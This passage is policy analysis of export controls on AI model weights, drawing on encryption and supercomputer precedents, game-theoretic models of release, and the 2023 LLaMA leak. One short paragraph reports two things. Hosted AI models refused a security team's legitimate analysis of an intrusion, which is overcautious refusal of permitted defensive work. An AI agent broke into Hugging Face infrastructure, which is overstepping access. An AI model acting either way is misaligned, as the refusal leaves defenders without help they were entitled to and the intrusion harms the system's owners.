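Export licensing works because a foreign buyer needs a seller. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the buyer no longer needs the company that trained it, and a licence requirement restricts only the people who comply with it. This argument is very hard to rebut for published weights.

It is less clear how far the argument extends to comparable items. US officials faced that question in the 1990s over encryption. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) described a conflict between intelligence agencies that needed to intercept foreign communications and US businesses that needed secure products to use and sell.

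Critics of the controls pointed to the number of foreign alternatives. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms, with keys longer than the 56-bit US standard. The researchers judged foreign and US products similar in quality on average.

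Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey, and the researchers found most of the new products through web searches. The count is therefore better evidence of what companies advertised than of how well their products worked. In a 1996 study that Hoffman and colleagues summarise, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency warned that some foreign products might be less secure than their labels indicated and that customers could not tell.

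The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that anyone abroad could download the source code for most popular strong encryption algorithms for free, and concluded that export controls were futile at best. President Clinton had rejected that reasoning in a 1996 executive order, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes. The order stated that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. It exempted encryption from the foreign availability procedure, so the Commerce Secretary could consider availability but was not bound by it.

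The order kept the supporting facts classified, but its position has a plausible explanation. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, noted that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. Controls could therefore affect careless criminals, who would use whatever came with popular software, even if careful ones could still find a strong foreign product.

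The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) relaxed the controls in January 2000. Companies could export encryption products of any strength to non-government customers in most of the world after a technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, though other sales to governments generally still needed a licence. Developers could post unrestricted source code online without a review if they notified the bureau. The bureau processed 1,094 encryption licence applications in fiscal year 2000, 37 percent fewer than the year before, and denied nine.

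The relaxation freed many unpublished products, so it is a precedent for freeing comparable items. But officials chose to relax the controls, partly to promote electronic commerce, and they kept the power to review products. The relaxation did not follow automatically from a foreign product going on sale.

The government also repeatedly relaxed its controls on powerful computers, whose performance it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, record a limit of 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit varied by country. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 limit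 would have covered them.

Buyers could also get around the limits by linking weaker machines. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for China and Russia was 28,000. GAO called the control system ineffective. But clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match the capabilities of a single powerful machine.

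Officials were less careful about checking whether comparable computers were available. They based the 1996 increase largely on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence or analysis behind that conclusion. GAO's enquiries suggested that countries such as China and Russia could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had controls similar to those of the United States.

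The 2002 increase rested on a prediction that machines of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early that year. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. *Export Controls* (2002), a GAO report, found that only one of the ten companies the White House had named, the American company Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce officials told GAO that they had done no foreign availability study because industry had made its case informally.

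The government changed its performance measure in 2006 and set a new limit of 0.75 "weighted teraflops". Officials attributed the limit partly to widespread foreign availability, but GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that they could not document how they had arrived at the number. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions since 2002, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit.

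Controls on less powerful computers became futile, but officials also decontrolled more powerful machines without showing that buyers could get them elsewhere. A floating threshold for model weights would avoid part of this problem, because anyone can check whether a file is public. Someone would still have to judge whether an unpublished model is comparable to a public one, and companies that want to export unpublished models have a reason to exaggerate the similarity.

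*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) sets out premises that a computer control must satisfy, including that countries of concern could use the machines for important military work and that the machines have features that make effective control possible. Published weights fail the second of these, however dangerous they are. Alder's private weights still meet it because they are on Alder's servers. The futility argument applies to Alder's weights only if foreign buyers can already get the same capability from Birch's model.

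### Lost sales and influence

When a foreign customer can buy a substitute, a control may move the sale to another country without denying the customer anything. Brokat, a German company, was the standard example in the encryption dispute. According to a 1998 report by a US government advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than Netscape or Microsoft browsers provided. Within about four years it had half the European internet banking market. Encryption accounted for no more than a tenth of its revenue, so US firms had lost much more than encryption sales.

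Controls also hurt US companies' reputations. Some foreign sellers told customers that American products came with red tape and weak encryption. The advisory committee reported that customers often heard from their own governments and local security companies that all US encryption products had a back door for the US government. A customer who believed this might avoid US products even after the controls ended.

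The size of the losses is harder to estimate. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the National Academy of Sciences that export controls cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year, but that figure covers all export controls, not just those on items available elsewhere. The 1996 government study found that the US software industry still dominated world markets, although the controls might have discouraged US companies from improving their products' security. The direct burden on computer exports eventually became small. The Department of Commerce approved 13 licence applications in fiscal year 2005, worth nearly $4.4 million, and denied none for countries such as China and Russia. These figures leave out sales that companies never attempted, and they are low partly because the government had already raised the limits so far.

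The cost argument mostly supports decontrolling comparable items. Birch has given its weights away, so requiring a licence for them would cost it few sales. If Alder's comparable model needs a licence, Alder could lose a customer who would have paid for a private copy but uses Birch's model instead. The argument is weak if Alder's model is much better, because the customer then has no real substitute and might wait for a licence.

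Competition can also lead a government to loosen a control when the risk has not changed. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised that US exporters would not be disadvantaged if the European Union freed its own encryption trade. In October it let companies export most encryption products to the EU and eight other countries once they had notified the bureau, without the usual 30-day wait. This was a reasonable response to a rival's rules, but it did not show that the exports had become safer.

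### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction may also delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model or train its own, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software probably cannot.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study a laboratory whose AI model is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish them immediately with or without safeguards. If it restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders may still obtain a substitute through theft, a foreign release, their own development or other routes.

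The substitute reaches each group at a random time, with a constant rate λ, so the group's average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table also includes opportunistic misusers, who would misuse a model that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble to find one.

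| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 | Near 0 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | Very long |
| Chance of having one after a year of restriction | 61% | 50% | Near 0 |
| Increase in that chance if the laboratory publishes immediately | 39 points | 50 points | Nearly 100 points |

Commey also calculates each group's expected years of access, discounting later years at a rate ρ. The total is λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)], where λ is the rate at which the group gains access. This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when their λ is higher than the defenders'. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86.

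That advantage is not enough to justify release. Release closes the gap by giving everyone access, including adversaries who would otherwise have had to wait and who may be able to do more with the model than defenders can. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but also get five times as much use from the model, so release still adds more to their expected capability. Defenders must also turn access into a working fix and install it before it protects anyone. Release also helps opportunistic misusers and may cause irreversible losses.

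All else equal, the case for release gets stronger as adversaries find substitutes faster, because restriction delays them less. In a simplified version of the model, there may be a rate above which publishing is better than controlled access. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is severe enough, no such rate exists.

Commey compared the policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access was best in 18.3 percent of them. That share depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 percent in the highest. It was 25.3 percent in the quarter with the slowest adversary substitution and 12.9 percent in the quarter with the fastest. These percentages are not probabilities, and the overall share was 7.7 percent with narrower ranges of assumptions and 32.3 percent with wider ones.

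With the baseline values, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing it. Commey does not recommend that particular delay, because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis. The baseline values are also only illustrative. Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders obtain adequate substitutes, how long defenders take to deploy protection, or how much harm comes from attackers who could act only after a public release.

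The futility argument is weaker for opportunistic misusers, who may not be able to get an item that a government can. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has stolen Alder's weights. Restricting the model no longer keeps it from that service, but publishing it would still help thousands of less capable people. In Commey's version of this case, release is better only if its benefits to defenders and other users outweigh the added misuse and any irreversible losses.

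If Birch has published an equally capable model, opportunists can use that one instead, and restricting Alder's model prevents much less. Commey's model does not fully capture this case because it assumes that adversaries and defenders obtain substitutes independently, whereas a public release reaches both at once. Access may still be unequal, because some of the largest open-weight models need dozens of specialised chips to run.

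Removing a licence requirement is also different from publishing. If the government decontrolled Alder's model, Alder could send the weights to foreign customers, but opportunists would get them only if a copy leaked. Commey's results about release therefore apply only indirectly to a floating threshold.

Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one real case. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused requests containing real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so we do not know how often such refusals happen or how much GLM 5.2 contributed.

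The commercial providers' own safeguards caused those refusals, not export controls. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards and having a tested self-hosted model ready as a backup. The incident is a good reason to let defenders have downloadable models, but it does little to justify letting Alder export unpublished weights without a licence.

### Free speech

People who wanted to publish encryption code also challenged the export rules under the First Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* discusses. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction imposed before someone speaks). The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals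 court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but recognised that national security could justify regulating the code.

The argument is probably weaker for model weights. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. However, researchers study weights with software, and publishing the weights lets others check a scientific claim.

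If the free-speech argument succeeds, it protects publication whether or not a comparable model is already available. Birch would have the right to publish even the first model of its kind. Alder would gain nothing, because it wants to sell private copies, not publish its weights. A government could therefore exempt published weights on free-speech grounds and still require a licence for every comparable model that remains private.

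## The argument that availability rules reward leaks and early release

Critics of availability-based decontrol make two claims that are easy to confuse. The rule-setting claim is that whoever is most willing to distribute a model in effect decides which models stay restricted. The incentive claim is that some people leak or publish models because doing so lifts a control, or do it sooner than they otherwise would. The argument has four premises:

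1. A control lapses when someone distributes the controlled item or something comparable.
2. Any one of many actors can distribute it, and nobody can undo the distribution.
3. No official can refuse the lapse.
4. Some of these actors gain from the lapse, or escape the costs of causing it.

The first three premises are enough to support the rule-setting claim. If one upload lifts a control and no official can prevent that, the control lasts only until the least cautious holder of the weights uploads them, even if that person has never heard of export rules. The incentive claim also needs the fourth premise, because a rule doesn't give people a reason to act if they gain nothing from it. A small gain is enough if they escape the bad consequences.

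Section 734.7 satisfies the first three premises for a published file. The AI Diffusion Rule's floating threshold, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted would rise automatically, came close to satisfying them for comparable closed models too. The foreign availability procedure does not satisfy the third premise, because officials make the decision.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned that the 2025 rule might "incentivize open-source migration as an escape hatch". A developer in India or the United Arab Emirates that trained an advanced model on US-controlled chips would have needed US permission to export the closed weights, but not to publish them. CSIS expected such countries to favour open-weight development as a result. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025),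 another think tank, called the rule's control of closed models but not equivalent open ones a "counterproductive imbalance", though its main concern was American competitiveness.

Lawyers have argued that availability rules can reward leaks of trade secrets, which lose legal protection when they become generally known. The law firm Thompson Coburn warns that if every disclosure on the internet ended protection, the rule would encourage people to steal secrets and post them.

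### The unilateralist's curse

The rule-setting claim is an instance of a more general problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but can only estimate whether it would. If the members decide separately, the action happens whenever the most optimistic one favors it. It therefore happens too often, even though everyone means well and the estimates are not biased on average.

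If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value of the action is −1 and the members' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent with four members and 82 percent with ten.

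One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Because this one group disagreed, the four governments' restraint failed to keep the mechanism secret.

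The same formula applies to weights, whatever a holder's reasons for releasing them. Suppose ten organisations or people hold weights that would lift a control if published, and each has a 5 percent chance of releasing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. This is the rule-setting problem, and it exists even if the prospect of decontrol gives no one an incentive to release. The incentive claim concerns only the increase above 40 percent, for example to 57 percent if the prospect of decontrol raises each holder's chance to 8 percent.

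Adding holders has much the same effect as giving existing ones a reason to release. The chance that at least one holder releases is 56 percent with sixteen holders at 5 percent each, and also with one holder at 30 percent and nine at 5 percent. The second case shows why the fourth premise requires only that *some* actors gain.

The formula assumes that holders decide independently. If they all react to the same events, such as a foreign release, the chance that at least one acts is lower than the formula gives.

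Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They might share information, take a vote, require a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to an existing institution such as the law. A licensing agency can play this role because it makes one decision for everyone. Automatic decontrol returns that decision to the individual holders. But a national agency solves the problem only within its own country, because if every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government determines whether weights are released.

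The strongest reply is that acting alone often turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them.

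This reply limits what the rule-setting claim can prove about weights. If a release would do more good than harm, having many possible releasers is an advantage, because one overcautious company cannot block the release. The claim is about who decides, and whether they decide badly depends on the model.

### When a release pays

The incentive claim depends on what each actor stands to gain and lose. Releasing weights pays when

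gain from decontrol + other gains > lost exclusivity + expected penalty.

Lost exclusivity is the value an actor gives up when it is no longer one of the few with the weights. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The actor counts harm to other people only as far as it bears that harm or cares about it. Commey makes the same point about a private laboratory, which weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears.

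Suppose Birch expects publication to bring it $100 million through wider adoption of its technology, and decontrol to bring another $40 million. Birch owns the weights, so it faces no penalty. Publishing pays if exclusivity is worth less than $140 million. But if exclusivity is worth less than $100 million, Birch would publish even without decontrol. Decontrol therefore changes its decision only when exclusivity is worth between $100 million and $140 million.

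Birch's gain from decontrol is also smaller than it first appears, because a company cannot sell copies of a model it gives away. It mainly gains the freedom to export related products, such as private models built on the published one. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted those private models as long as their extra training stayed within a limit.

| Actor | Gain from decontrol | Other gains | Lost exclusivity | Expected penalty |
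|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Almost none | Principle, revenge or a bribe | Small | High |
| Anonymous outsider | Almost none | Attention or ideology | None, unless they could sell the weights | Low |
| Lagging company | Varies with the rule | Adoption, reputation, outside improvements | Small | None |
| Leading company | Moderate | Adoption, reputation | Very large | None |
| Foreign government | Varies | Weaker US companies, influence abroad | Small for a domestic model, large for stolen weights | Low |

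An insider, such as an employee with access to the weights, has little reason to care about export licences. A leak reduces the value of any shares the insider owns in the company, and may also lead to dismissal, a lawsuit and prosecution. Insiders do leak, but decontrol is unlikely to be their motive unless somebody who benefits from it pays them.

An anonymous outsider, such as a hacker, has less to lose, because the weights belong to someone else and the chance of punishment may be slight. A minor motive can therefore be enough to prompt a leak, but that motive is rarely decontrol. A hacker who wanted money would do better to sell the weights privately, because publishing them would ruin the sale.

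Trade secret law penalises people unevenly after a leak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, summarises 1995 cases in which courts held that material posted online was no longer secret. According to its *Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets*, the person who first posts a secret may be liable, but someone who merely downloads it is not. Similarly, a leaker of model weights would take most of the legal risk, while companies that did nothing wrong would benefit from the decontrol.

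Courts sometimes protect a trade secret even after it has been posted online. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, who lived in Norway, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and other websites soon copied it. A California trial court ordered several people to stop posting it and held that its appearance online had not destroyed the trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California assumed, without deciding, that this finding was right and held that the order did not violate the First Amendment. The trial judge had acknowledged that the order might be hard to enforce. A court can thus deny leakers the legal result they want, but Section 734.7 gives export officials no similar discretion over a file that counts as published.

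A lagging company gives up less by publishing its model because customers already prefer better ones. It may gain users, a reputation and free improvements from outside developers. But under a floating threshold, a company whose model is clearly worse than the best published one probably needs no licence. The companies with the most to gain from decontrol have models slightly better than the best published one but much worse than the leader's. These companies still need a licence, and they lose little by giving up exclusivity.

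The leading company would gain far more from exclusivity than from decontrol. Publication would let competitors host its model, study it and build on it. Commey lists several private benefits of keeping a model closed, including subscription revenue, users' dependence, usage data and control over the products built on it. A licence requirement takes away only some foreign business, whereas publication undercuts sales at home and abroad.

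The value of a lead falls over time. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A leading company may therefore lose little by publishing last year's model. Under a floating threshold, however, publishing an old model lifts controls only if it is better than every model already published.

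A foreign government's incentive to publish model weights depends on whose weights they are. If it has stolen a US company's best model, publishing it would give away a secret advantage and might expose the theft. If one of its own developers has a model somewhat behind the US leaders, the government would lose little by publication, which may take customers from American companies. US penalties would hardly matter in either case. Decontrol helps a government most directly in the case CSIS describes, where publication frees a country's own model from US export rules. A government whose developers don't need US permission to export gains nothing comparable.

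### Formal models of the choice to open a model

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies an exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act, which frees open-source models from some documentation duties. In the paper's model, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another company then adapts the AI model to a particular use, and the two share the revenue. If openness falls below a legal threshold *θ*, the developer pays a regulatory cost *p*.

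Opening the model just enough to qualify pays when

*p* > *θ*(*δα₁* + *α₀* − *εα₁* − *cα₁*).

Here *α₀* is the model's original performance and *α₁* is its performance after adaptation. The developer loses revenue at a rate *δ* and pays release costs that rise with *α₀*. In return, it gains reputation at a rate *ε* and saves on running the model for customers, at a rate *c*. This is the payoff condition from the previous section, with *p* as the gain from decontrol.

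The result depends heavily on the model's performance. This example uses the paper's example values of 0.15 for *ε* and 0.01 for *c*, and assumes that *δ* and *θ* are both 0.5 and that adaptation improves the model only slightly. A developer then opens a model with a performance of 1 if the regulatory cost exceeds about 0.67, and a model with a performance of 5 if the cost exceeds about 3.35. A moderate regulatory cost therefore leads developers of weaker models to open them, while developers of stronger models accept the cost and keep theirs closed.

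This supports the incentive claim in principle, because an exemption can lead a developer to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed. It also suggests that the effect is weakest at the frontier, where officials are most worried. But Qiu and colleagues generally treat openness as beneficial and leave safety risks out of their own model.

Data on past releases fit the same pattern. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for each additional ten points by which it led on a 100-point benchmark. This correlation does not prove that the lead caused the decision. Habibi also found that large technology companies were more likely to open their models than other for-profit developers. In Habibi's theory, a company with many products benefits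 when outsiders improve its model, until its own resources far exceed what outsiders could add.

Habibi's model also predicts that a company with a large lead may want to slow its open rivals. Such a company might respond to a floating-threshold control by lobbying against open releases, which is the opposite of what the incentive claim predicts.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the problem of keeping customers. In the paper's economic model, a business customer gets better at using a developer's AI model over time, which makes the customer reluctant to switch. But the more the developer discloses, the more easily the customer can adapt a competitor's model. When the learning effect is weak, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When the effect is stronger, the developer restricts disclosure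 to keep the customer. When it is stronger still, the developer charges less and can disclose more again.

A developer may therefore become more or less open for reasons unrelated to export rules. Xu and colleagues mention Meta, which made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. No company needed a US licence to export weights at either time.

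### Waiting for someone else to publish

None of these three models includes a threshold that one company's release can raise for its competitors. Such a threshold gives every company, including Alder, a reason to wait for someone else to publish.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of *n* similar companies gains *D* if anyone publishes, and that a company which publishes itself pays a net cost *C*, smaller than *D*. They decide at the same time and cannot make deals. If they all use the same strategy, each publishes with a probability *p* that makes publishing and waiting equally attractive:

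(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *C*/*D*.

If decontrol is worth $100 million to each company and publishing costs $60 million, each of two companies has a 40 percent chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With ten companies, each has a 5.5 percent chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one does falls to 43 percent. If publishing costs more than $100 million, no company publishes.

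Adding companies therefore makes a release less likely here, unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where adding holders makes it more likely. The results differ because these companies care only about the payoff and can rely on each other to make the release, while each holder in the earlier calculation had a fixed chance of acting.

Real companies differ, and the release will probably come from whichever has the least to lose. That company may well have wanted to publish anyway, in which case its competitors benefit from the decontrol by luck. Companies that would benefit are also less likely to wait for one another if they can cooperate. Habibi cites research showing that companies sometimes jointly develop open-source alternatives to avoid depending on a supplier. They could fund an open model together to escape a control in the same way, though each would still be tempted to let the others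 pay.

### Objections to the incentive claim

The most obvious objection is that people who release weights usually have stronger reasons than decontrol. Companies want users, cheap improvements and influence over technical standards, and leakers may act on principle or for attention. This is probably right, and it limits how large the effect can be, but the exemption can still tip decisions that were already close. In the example above, Birch publishes mainly for the $100 million from wider adoption, yet the extra $40 million can decide the matter. The objection also doesn't affect the rule-setting claim, because an upload can end a control whatever the uploader's motive.

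Penalties are a good way to deter insiders. Suppose that six of the ten holders in the earlier example are employees whom US courts can reach, and that the threat of prosecution cuts each employee's yearly chance of leaking from 5 percent to 1 percent. The yearly chance that someone releases the weights then falls from 40 percent to 23 percent. Even if the employees never leaked, the chance would still be 19 percent because of the other four holders. Penalties do much less to deter anonymous hackers and foreign governments, and they don't apply to a company that lawfully publishes its own model.

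BIS could also narrow an exemption after seeing people exploit it, and a company that expects this has less to gain from exploiting it. If Birch thinks a quick amendment would halve the value of decontrol from $40 million to $20 million, the exemption affects its decision only when exclusivity is worth between $100 million and $120 million. An amendment could also put Alder's unpublished model back under control before Alder exports it.

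This answer works less well for the published file, and even for unpublished models it depends on how quickly BIS can act. The threat of an amendment may even lead companies to release weights earlier, if they think that weights published before the change will stay exempt.

### What would count as evidence

A release followed by decontrol would not confirm the incentive claim, because the developer might have released the model anyway. Internal documents showing that a company weighed the export exemption before publishing would be much better evidence. So would proof that a company that needed decontrol had paid for a leak or for another developer's release.

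Without such documents, researchers could look at when models were released. If a licence requirement for models above a certain size led companies to publish early, releases of models just above the limit should cluster before the compliance date, with no similar rise among models just below it. Under a floating threshold, the extra releases should come mainly from companies whose models are slightly better than the best published one. If BIS later narrowed the exemption, those releases should become less common. A rise in open releases at every level of capability would suggest commercial motives instead.

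No company ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, so it offers almost no data of this kind. Leaks are rarer than releases and harder to study statistically, so researchers would have to rely mostly on what is known about each leaker's motives. They would also have to consider the date of each leak. LLaMA leaked in 2023, when no US rule required a licence to export model weights, so the leaker cannot have been trying to lift such a requirement.

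## Leaks: the 2023 release of LLaMA weights

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. It shows how weights can leak when decontrol is not a motive.

### From approved researchers to everyone

Meta's managers disagreed in early 2023 about how openly to release the model. According to The New York Times (2023), the chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued that outside developers would quickly improve an open model and help Meta catch up with its competitors. The legal and policy teams answered that Meta would be blamed for any misuse, when regulators were already watching the company.

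Meta chose a restricted release for LLaMA. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), posted on 24 February, described four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, or weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed them to use it only for non-commercial research. The New York Times reported that Meta gave the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

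About a week after the announcement, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another, so no single website has to host it. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time. An engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones told The Verge that they matched.

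Meta could not contain the copies. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, gave an account in an interview with The Verge and later posted the transcript under the username shawwn. Presser found a working Meta download link that the leaker had accidentally included in the torrent, and shared the link on Twitter. Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads, announced the new address, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

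Meta also sent takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asserted copyright in LLaMA and asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove Presser's download tool. GitHub acted against the tool and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. This made the weights harder for a casual user to find, but people could still get them through the torrent.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley's office released the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little the company had done to protect it. Their nine questions, none of which concerned export controls, included how many researchers had received the weights, how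 Meta had vetted the recipients, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to make public.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*).

### What is known about the leaker

Presser did not think the leaker worked for Meta. The torrent contained the kind of link Meta sent to approved applicants, so one of them had probably posted the files. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, but Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

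Analytics India Magazine reported that the files contained an identifier Meta could use to trace the leaker. Presser also expected that Meta could match the download link to a person. Meta did not appear to have acted against the leaker in the first few days.

The reports give no motive for the leak. The leaker posted the torrent in a discussion thread for people who tested chatbots, especially for role-playing, and may have just wanted to give them a new model to play with. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's official GitHub page, next to a link to Meta's application form, to "save bandwidth". The proposal looks like a joke about the approval process, but whoever made it may not have been the leaker.

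The only restriction the leaker is known to have evaded was Meta's own. An approved applicant could already use the weights for research, so leaking them did not improve that person's access. The leaker also gave up very little, because a copy that thousands of other people can get has almost no exclusive value. The main deterrent was the risk of punishment, which the leaker probably had not considered carefully, since the files included a personal download link.

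Meta's approval process would have been fragile even if nearly every recipient was trustworthy. If 4,000 people each independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^4000, or 98 percent. If each person's chance is only 1 in 10,000, it is still 33 percent. Fewer people may have had the weights in the first week, and the real probabilities are unknown, but a developer that shares weights this widely should expect a leak.

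### Whether the leaked weights were "published"

LLaMA's weights were not "published" under the US export rules while Meta chose who received them. The torrent made them available to everyone. The remaining question is whether they were available "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination", which the rules also require for publication.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* is less clear about whether recipients could share the weights than its reputation as a research-only licence suggests. Recipients could not transfer the licence or grant rights to anyone else. But it allowed them to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, and required them to attach the licence to any copies they distributed. It had no confidentiality clause and did not mention weights by name, only "any computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software".

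Meta could still argue that the leaker breached the licence by posting the files on 4chan for any use. That would make the leaker liable, but the weights could still count as published. In its notice to GitHub, Meta relied mainly on copyright, which BIS has said does not count as a restriction on dissemination. A trade secret argument would also have been difficult, because Meta had given the weights to thousands of outsiders under a licence that did not require them to keep the weights secret.

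The weights therefore probably counted as published once the torrent was up. This made little practical difference in 2023, because LLaMA was an unlisted item and would have needed an export licence only in special cases. Publication would have ended even that requirement under the EAR. LLaMA's own licence separately required users to obey export and sanctions laws. People could download the file without first asking an official whether it counted as published.

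### The leak and the 2025 threshold

The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated LLaMA as far too small to matter. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations.

The rule's threshold was 10^26 operations, about 180 times higher. Meta would have needed roughly 256 trillion training tokens to reach it with a model of the same size.

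The leak could not have raised the floating threshold either. Meta had shown that about 5.5 × 10^23 operations were enough to train LLaMA and had described its method in a paper, so an efficient developer could have matched the model with at most about that many. The leak would therefore not have changed the controls on any closed model, even if BIS accepted that leaked weights count as published.

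LLaMA would have left the 2025 rule's threshold unchanged only because BIS set the minimum so high. Suppose that a government in early 2023 had controlled closed models trained with more than 10^23 operations, with the same kind of floating threshold, and that LLaMA was the best published model. The leak, by an anonymous 4chan user, could then have raised the threshold to as much as 5.5 × 10^23. At that level, a company with a closed model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations would no longer have needed a licence.

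### The effect on access

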